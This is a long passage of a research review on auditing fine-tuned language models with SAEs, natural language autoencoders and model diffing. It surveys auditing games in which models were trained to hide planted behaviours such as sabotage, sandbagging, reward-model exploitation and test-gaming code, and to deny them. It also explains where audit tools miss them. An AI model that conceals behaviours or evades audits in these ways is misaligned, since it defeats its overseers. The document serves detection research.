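In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the targeted weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models still performed about as well as new ones trained on the pruned models. Pruning a quarter of the SAEs' own weights also gave comparable results, which suggests the SAEs had spare capacity.

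A later paper explains why the pruning method matters. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, start from an inequality. If x is the original activation, x′ the changed one and f the SAE, then

‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L) × ‖x′ − x‖

The left side is the SAE's error on the changed model, which can't exceed the original error plus a term that grows with the distance the activation moved. L is the most the SAE's output can change per unit of change in its input. The same reasoning would cover fine-tuning, since it doesn't depend on why the activation moved. However, L exists only if the SAE's output has no sudden jumps. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs switch latents on and off abruptly, so the inequality does not strictly hold for the Gemma SAEs in the experiments or for the Qwen SAEs the company would use.

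By this reasoning, SparseGPT should do the least harm, since it limits that movement most directly, followed by Wanda and then magnitude pruning. In the experiments, magnitude pruning did do the most harm, but Wanda did slightly less than SparseGPT. The table shows results for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, which pruning harmed most, with half the weights removed. Prediction match compares the model's output with and without the SAE's reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match. The bias-removal score measures how much an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, weakens when researchers switch off the latents tied to it. The selectivity score measures whether switching off one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected.

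| Pruning method | Prediction match | Bias removal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |

With Wanda, prediction match did not fall, but bias removal dropped by a fifth and selectivity by more than a quarter. Gupte and colleagues point out that the average score can be 0.99 even when 5% of latents behave incorrectly, if the others compensate.

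Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give the most extreme example of a misleading average in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with Wanda and applied the official SAE. Unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 64 to more than 34,000, so the model could no longer predict text usefully. They conclude that developers can keep using existing SAEs after moderate Wanda pruning. But the perplexity figures suggest that an SAE can still reconstruct a model's activations accurately when the model no longer works.

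They also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and found that rare latents were much more likely than common ones to have a match in the other model's SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, with 30% of weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, against 15% of the most frequent fifth. An auditor looking for a rare trigger may not be able to rely on this result, because the SAEs compared apparently began from the same random weights. Training adjusts rarely active latents less often, so they may match partly because they stayed near their shared starting point. SAEs that began from different random weights had fewer than 4% of their latents in common, even on the same model.

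The company is more likely to compress its model by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the Gemma models and SAEs with 16 bits per number instead of 32 made a negligible difference. Compression to four bits is much coarser, and Gupte, Zhang and Khalili leave quantization to future work. The simplest precaution is to audit the fine-tuned model before compressing it, then repeat the output tests on the compressed version.

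### Text explainers on fine-tuned copies

NLAs, which describe activations in sentences, face the same difficulty because each was trained on a single model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the four released NLAs on twelve fine-tuned copies. Each copy was a LoRA fine-tune that hinted at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never said it. Without further training, the NLAs produced descriptions containing the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

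Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an NLA's descriptions depend on the activation itself or only on the text around it. They looked at positions where three copies of the same base model had received the same text, with none of the secret words in it. The descriptions contained the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of these positions, and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

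Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured reuse more broadly in October. They had 20 secret-word copies of each of the four models and several other fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. They used the usual NLA reconstruction score, on which 1 is perfect, and also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

shift = ‖h_copy − h_base‖² / (average squared distance of the base model's activations from their mean)

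The vectors are first rescaled to the same length. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means a change about as large as the usual spread between neutral prompts.

| Model | Median shift on secret-word prompts | Change in score on secret-word prompts | Change in score on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
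| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The NLA's reconstructions got clearly worse only on copies of the largest model. That model's NLA had started from a higher score, but it still rebuilt the copies' activations about as well as the Qwen NLA rebuilt those of the original Qwen model. Scores did not change significantly on copies of Qwen trained on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The released NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

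Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA, which takes little compute because it only requires running some prompts through both models. The shift is only a rough guide, since Gemma 3 27B had a large shift but lost little. These results suggest that the company could train one NLA on its base model and reuse it for every light fine-tune it makes later.

### Describing the difference between two models

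An NLA can also describe what fine-tuning changed. The auditor runs the same prompt through both models, subtracts the base model's activation from the copy's at the same token, and gives the NLA the difference. NLAs are trained only on whole activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether NLAs could describe the results of adding and subtracting them. They used the activations of single words to form analogies, such as "Greece" minus "Athens" plus "Baghdad", which should give "Iraq". At the best position, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the target word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one.

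They then applied the method to the 80 secret-word copies, using ordinary prompts about stories, hobbies and parties. The secret word appeared in the descriptions for most of the copies. The best positions to read were the fixed tokens that set up the conversation before the user's message. Activations there don't depend on what the user asks, so this part of the audit needs no special prompt or generated answer. The word often appeared at one of these positions but not at the next, so an auditor should read several. Some words, especially "book" and "song", appeared in descriptions of nearly every copy, so an auditor also needs to compare the results with those from other fine-tunes.

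These scores probably overstate what the company could achieve. The researchers knew the secret word and counted a success if any of four descriptions contained it. The company would have to notice the important word among many others without knowing what to look for. A broad slant may also leave a weaker or more varied trace than one hidden word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues list broader training objectives as future work.

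A broader test used the three copies of Qwen trained on bad advice. An AI agent used each tool's output to try to work out the purpose of the training, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with activation oracles, and 3.55 with a method designed for comparing activations. An agent without access to the internals averaged 1.80, but it could send the models only five prompts. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the financial or medical subject in passing. The agent tended to report the repeated style labels as its finding.

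### Training a released tool further

If a released SAE fits the copy badly, the developer can continue training it on the copy's activations, as Google DeepMind did for the chat versions of Gemma 3. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral base-model SAE on another 5 million tokens, after which it performed about as well on the chat model as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. It also handled the extremely large activations that the original could not.

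Processing 5 million tokens for one middle layer of the company's model would take less than ten minutes on an A100 running at half its peak speed. All 32 layers would take about an hour and cost roughly $2 at $2 per hour. Even if the cost were ten times higher, the engineer's time would cost more. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues needed 8.1 GPU-hours to train one SAE from scratch on a much smaller model.

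The choice of training text matters more than the price. Kissane and colleagues used general text, in which workplace disputes are rare. The company would do better to include its own model's answers to thousands of workplace questions, so that any new concept appears often enough for the SAE to learn it. The SAE may still miss a rare concept, because further training rewards low average error. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the latents remained as easy to interpret.

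NLAs can also improve with further training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the Qwen NLA for naming the secret words of six fine-tuned copies. On seven copies not used in training, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. This training requires copies whose secrets the trainer already knows, so the company could not do it with its own model alone.

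Continuing an SAE's training can also change what its latents mean, so the public labels may no longer fit. The company could compare each latent's direction before and after training and write new labels for those whose direction changed.

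## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The personnel-software company's model learned most of what it knows from Alibaba's training, so the company needs to audit only what its own few hundred examples changed. It has both Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the fine-tuned copy, so it can run the same text through each and look at the difference. Researchers call this model diffing. The simplest version scored highest when Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared it with NLAs and activation oracles.

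### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced this version as the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It uses no SAE and trains nothing. They run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each position j, they average the difference:

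δ_j = average of (h_j in the copy − h_j in the base model)

The passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Averaging mostly cancels out the changes that depend on the passage, leaving what the copy adds regardless of the passage.

They then translate δ_j into words. One technique multiplies it by the matrix the model uses to score output tokens. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and records which token the model predicts. For a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

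The researchers also steer the copy by adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations while it answers 20 everyday requests. When they asked the financial copy for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. Finally, an agent based on GPT-5 reads the tokens and the steered answers, sends a few prompts to both models if its budget allows, and guesses what the training was for.

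Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned copies of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice, six to hide a secret word, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. A second language model, given the right answer, graded each guess from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
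|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The code is public, and the company could easily afford this comparison. An A100 at half its peak speed would take about six seconds to run 50,000 tokens through the lower halves of two nine-billion-parameter models, which is less time than loading them would take. The agent's use of a commercial model would probably be the largest expense.

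However, the company would learn less than the 91% figure suggests. To earn a grade of 2, the agent only has to identify the rough subject. For a copy trained on bad medical advice, it could do so by answering "medicine" without noticing that the advice was bad. The company already knows that it trained its model on personnel questions, so it needs the agent to earn the higher grades, which require noticing something wrong. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably detected a problem in three of the six bad-advice copies. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the method on three of these, it averaged 4.20 for risky financial advice but 2.93 for bad medical advice.

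*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that none of the 33 copies had a triggered backdoor, so its results don't cover hidden triggers. Another method, Watch the Weights, has been tested on triggers. It looks for the directions that the change in weights writes most strongly into the residual stream. A developer who used LoRA already has that change, as the product θ_B θ_A. The two sets of results use different measures, so they don't show which method is better.

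### Why narrow training leaves such clear traces

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by keeping "cake" slightly active all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the copy's activation that lies along δ with the base model's:

h_new = h_copy + P (h_base − h_copy)

P is the matrix that keeps only the component along δ. Replacing that component made all three small models the researchers tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the bias had helped with those documents. It made Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfitted. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse on ordinary text, by about as much as when the researchers replaced other directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned Gemma's activations had moved so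 far that any replacement was disruptive.

If the traces come from training data that is too uniform, more varied data should weaken them. To test this, the researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 passages weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may explain part of the effect.

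The bad-advice copies are more worrying because adding unrelated chats to their training data weakened the traces but only slightly reduced the misaligned answers. A developer who mixes in ordinary data to preserve the model's general abilities could therefore lose much of the evidence of the fine-tuning while most of the misaligned answers remain. Mixing doesn't always hide the traces, though. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding chat data only partly removed them, and that one cake-baking copy's activations looked less natural with the added data than without it.

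The company's small dataset may also make the audit harder. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents left a fainter trace, and a few hundred answers is far below 40,000. However, LoRA leaves traces nearly as strong as full fine-tuning does. The method also worked when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, even though ordinary chat training accounted for much of the difference.

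### Comparing next-token scores

Minder and colleagues noticed that the tokens they recovered were most relevant at the last layer, which suggests comparing the models' output scores directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this. For each position in a set of ordinary web passages, they compute how much fine-tuning raised the score of every token v in the vocabulary:

Δ_v = score of v in the copy − score of v in the base model

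The method keeps the K tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts how often each token makes the list. A model trained on cake recipes may favour "cake" a little even in the middle of a news report. Someone reading its answers would miss the change because the model would almost never write the word there, but counting across thousands of positions reveals it.

This method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, from pure fine-tuning data to one part in three, and the agent's guesses were also better. On models with many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them. Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that rise together. For a copy trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, the groups included one about baking, one about programming and one made up almost entirely of word fragments in capitals. The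 capitals came from the headings of the synthetic training documents, so a developer has to expect formatting habits among the results.

Like the Jacobian Lens, this method gives only single tokens, so if "grievance" appeared near the top, the company still couldn't tell which side its model now takes.

### Ranking the latents of an existing SAE

An SAE's latents can represent broader things than single words, such as a tone or a type of character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this to explain why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on insecure code or bad advice. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They then ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked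 each latent i by

change_i = average of f_i after fine-tuning − average of f_i before

The researchers took the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each one. For ten of them, adding the latent made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

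They explain this by proposing that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people. A malicious character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes that character more active, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds support by finding the relevant directions before any misaligned copy exists, which makes them more plausible as a cause. If many side effects arise this way, a released SAE is less likely to lack the relevant concepts than the earlier discussion suggests, because the base model already represents what fine-tuning brings out.

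The toxic persona latent separated every misaligned copy in the main experiments from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Those tests first detected a problem at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues call their own case relatively straightforward. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. The company doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for, and has no prompts or grader for it. As a partial check, the researchers repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Someone at the company could read the examples for 100 latents in a day or two, but couldn't use steering to tell which latents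 mattered without knowing which behaviour to measure.

With Qwen-Scope, the company can rank the latents without training anything. Most of the latents that rise will probably concern employment, because the training data did. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers a way to remove these by comparing the suspect copy with a second copy fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that latents reflecting only the subject cancel out. Fine-tuning a second copy on a few hundred examples is cheap, but it is difficult to write several hundred answers about hiring and dismissal that everyone accepts as neutral.

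### Crosscoders

A base-model SAE can't show a concept that only the copy has. A crosscoder is meant to. It is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary from both models at once. Each latent j has a single value f_j for a given token but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j(base) + b_base

ĥ_copy = Σ f_j d_j(copy) + b_copy

If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned copy, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero during training. The auditor can then list the latents with a large direction for the copy and almost none for the base model, and read their examples.

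Early crosscoders produced many such latents, and Minder and colleagues showed that most of those in their Gemma 2 2B experiment were false. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which charged each latent for its value times the combined length of its two directions:

penalty = Σ f_j (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(copy)‖)

If the base model represents a concept weakly, keeping a short base direction for it improves the reconstruction a little but adds to the penalty. Training may therefore remove that direction, making the concept look new even though both models have it. The penalty is also the same whether a concept has one shared latent or two separate ones. The researchers found pairs of latents, one apparently exclusive to the base model and one to the chat model, whose directions were identical.

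To catch these errors, they measured how well each supposedly new latent helped explain the base model's activations. They compared the multiple of the latent that best fit the base model's activations, β_base, with the one that best fit the fine-tuned copy's, β_copy. The ratio β_base / β_copy should be near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for a shared one. They also replaced the penalty with a rule, similar to TopK, that keeps a fixed number of latents active on average. The resulting crosscoder had few false differences, and its chat-specific latents included ones for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request.

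Dictionary size can also distort the comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which shared and exclusive latents seemed to differ when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 known factors, but not when 4,096 latents covered 450.

After narrow fine-tuning, the new rule usually misses small changes specific to the fine-tuned copy, because nearly all the active latents represent shared concepts, which help reconstruct both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some latents for the difference between the two models' activations and adds a loss term that trains them to reconstruct it.

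Kocher and colleagues' description of crosscoders as computationally prohibitive seems too strong for a single layer of a model this size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each pair of models. With that much data, training a crosscoder with 65,536 latents on one middle layer of the company's two models would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a little over four A100-hours at half the chip's peak speed, or about $9, and even several times that would be affordable. The larger drawback is that the latents are unlabeled and fit only this pair of models, so the company would have to train and interpret another crosscoder after each new round of fine-tuning.

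The comparison could instead start from a released sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that trains a base-model SAE further in stages: on the base model reading the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model reading the original kind of text, and on the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. Only latents that appear exclusively in the last case are likely to come from fine-tuning.

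Training two SAEs independently and comparing them is riskier. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) reports features found only in a copy trained to have a particular personality, and links some of them to the copy's habit of recombining memorised details into fictional events. But Borobia and colleagues found that even on the same model, two SAEs that start from different random weights share few latents. Kroonen AI reports no control for this, so some of the features may be unique to that copy only by chance.

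### Asking a language model to compare the answers

These methods should be compared with a simpler one, reading what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the copy gives shorter answers".

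The rival method fed the studied models' answers to Llama 3.3 70B and used Goodfire's SAE to find latents that were active more often on one model's text. Both methods therefore relied only on the studied models' outputs, so the study doesn't show how comparing outputs would fare against ADL or a crosscoder.

A language model checked each hypothesis by judging new answers to 500 other prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy is the share of those on which it was stronger in the predicted model. The methods did about equally well on both measures. Average accuracy was above 87% for two copies with planted behaviours. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it was 63% with the language-model method and 72% with the SAE.

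The SAE's hypotheses were often too literal. The language model reported that a newer Gemini used tables to organise information, while the SAE reported more pipe and hyphen characters. On a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The language model's hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts, so a person sampling a few dozen answers might have seen harmful advice once or not at all.

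Both methods failed to reveal that a copy of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. The copy assumed this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Even on those, both the original and the copy assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. Better prompts might have too. The company's prompts should include questions about dismissals and pay disputes, as well as political and medical questions far from its training data, where Graham and colleagues saw unexpected shifts.

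Kempf and colleagues don't compare prices, but a rough estimate is possible. In the language-model method, each pair of answers and its prompt is at most about 2,500 tokens, so listing the differences across 1,000 pairs means reading 2.5 million tokens. Checking 40 hypotheses in batches of ten means reading the pairs four more times. At $1 per million tokens, the total is about $12.50. The SAE method needs the same checking but replaces the first reading with less than half an hour of computation on an A100. However, it requires running Llama 3.3 70B, which takes a machine with at least two large GPUs. The language-model method is therefore far easier to set up, though not much cheaper to run.

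### Broader fine-tuning

Most of these successes involve copies trained on one subject or one kind of bad answer. When Minder and colleagues applied ADL to ordinary chat training in three models, they found no clear trace. One apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, was a set of seven Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance". They also tried three models that other researchers had adapted for biomedical, food and satellite images. The traces were faint, but the agent could sometimes still identify what a model had been adapted for. It did better without sending any prompts, because it often guessed correctly from the ADL results and then abandoned the guess while questioning the model about images it couldn't send.

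Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied a much larger change, the training that teaches a model to reason at length. They kept the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained a small transcoder beside each one to supply whatever the reasoning model's MLP did differently:

MLP output in the reasoning model ≈ MLP output in the base model + T(x)

Every latent in T therefore represents part of the change, so this method, unlike a crosscoder, doesn't require deciding which latents are new. Training T took about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts.

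A language model then sorted the latents. About 48% looked like those found in any language model, which respond to punctuation or common words, and another 37% responded to mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% were obviously connected to reasoning. Some of the rest may reflect trivial changes, such as an MLP writing the same information in a slightly different direction, but removing them lowered the model's test scores.

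Within this large set, Hu and colleagues could still trace a specific habit, the use of hesitation words such as "wait", to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total. Removing those latents shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. But they knew which words to trace. A developer looking for an unknown side effect of training this broad would have to sort through more than 165,000 latents, most of them apparently ordinary.

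## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find an unknown problem in a model. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then investigate the model, and the first group checks their report against the behaviour it planted. The first group usually also trains the model to deny the behaviour, because otherwise the auditors could just ask the model about it.

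### Games with human auditors

Much later work builds on the auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 features of answers that reward models supposedly score highly. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as not telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal why.

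To succeed, the auditors had to work out that the model was exploiting what it took to be errors in its reward model. Noticing an odd behaviour, such as chocolate in a recipe, was not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Anthropic's later summary, some interpretability tools could lead an auditor to the answer in these earlier experiments, but they worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data.

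Games like this are hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) notes that people who have played once know the answer, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results. Results from four teams can show that the task is possible, but not how much any one tool contributed. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 game, the planted behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests. None of ten detection methods reliably identified the underperforming models, according to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

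*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes an auditing game in which one person worked mainly from transcripts. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

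The agent exposed only one of the three in its own reports. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence did not stand out in its overall summaries, which covered thousands of transcripts, many of them showing unrelated misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

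This auditing game was easy in one respect, because the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. It was more realistic than most because it also included harmless models, so it could test for false alarms. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one. However, he does this work in Anthropic's real audits, so the result is little evidence of how well someone without that experience would do with the same transcripts.

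### Agents in place of teams

An AI agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run the same game hundreds of times. Anthropic built an investigator agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In the reward-model game it won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate on new games may be lower.

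Two other agents had narrower tasks. One wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of its runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many possibly concerning transcripts.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning the reward-model game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the invented Oxford study, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. They suspect that the first SAE may work as a complicated way of searching the training data. A released SAE from Qwen-Scope has the same disadvantage as the second,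 because the Qwen Team trained Qwen-Scope without the company's questions and answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game in May 2026 with a newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. Without access to the target's training data, auditors with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary, while those without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They returned latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases.

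The result for NLAs is encouraging but hard to transfer to a borrowed NLA. The researchers started the NLA's training from a copy of the target, so it began with whatever the target had learned about the Oxford study. An NLA trained on the company's base model would have learned nothing from the company's fine-tuning. The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases, but never the reward model.

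NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. They mostly helped it connect a habit it had already noticed to the hidden motive. The company would probably care more about the habits, since training on a few hundred answers about hiring is unlikely to have given its model a secret goal.

Searching the training data was sometimes faster than any of this. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the cause was there and searched it first.

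### The AuditBench models

The reward-model game has one target, so a tool might do well on it by luck. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to test tools on many targets. It has 56 models. Most of the experiments use versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and a matching set is based on Qwen3 14B.

Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some appear in almost every conversation, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more upbeat. Others appear only with certain subjects or in certain situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another inserts hidden messages about AI welfare only when the context suggests it is generating training data, and another writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem.

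The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, both using LoRA. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour as something researchers had discovered in PRISM-4, the fictional assistant that all the models play.

At this stage, models trained on documents confessed to their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using two methods. The first trained the model to imitate conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The second, KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and reduced the rates to about 2% for models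 trained on documents and 1% for those trained on transcripts. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten predictions. A run counted as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each setting 16 times on each model, or 896 runs per tool.

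This scoring is generous because the agent gives ten predictions whether or not it has found anything. The benchmark also includes no harmless models, so it doesn't measure how often all ten would be wrong. A developer using the agent would have to check each prediction.

### What each tool added

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table gives the overall rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for settings with an extra tool.

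| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with prompts by the investigator | See below | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies 50 summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction to the activations that should make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Makes the target begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
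| User sampling with a helper model | Makes the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Makes the target continue plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |

Each of the three best tools uses a helper model to write a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts, then returns the target's responses. The same methods did not help the investigator when it had to write the prompts itself.

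None of the five white-box settings performed nearly as well as the helper-model tools. Two of them steered the model, and the other three used activation oracles, Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, and the logit lens. The logit lens is an older method, related to the Jacobian Lens, that applies the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The two strongest settings were activation oracles and steering vectors that pushed the model toward confessing, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

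Petri's score depends heavily on the starting prompts. Its standard instructions mostly set up high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. A company using a tool like this would do better to write its own instructions about dismissals and pay disputes.

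How the researchers trained the target model mattered at least as much as the tool. The last column compares the average of the five white-box settings with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Almost none |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
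| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type, transcripts with KTO, to 51.3% on the easiest, documents with imitation. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two types trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On transcripts with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

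The company trained its model on questions and answers, so the transcript models are the closer match, and the white-box tools hardly helped on those. But nobody has trained the company's model to hide its behaviour. Before transcript models were trained not to disclose their behaviour, they disclosed it on about one prompt in eleven, so asking the company's model directly, many times and in different words, is a sensible place to start.

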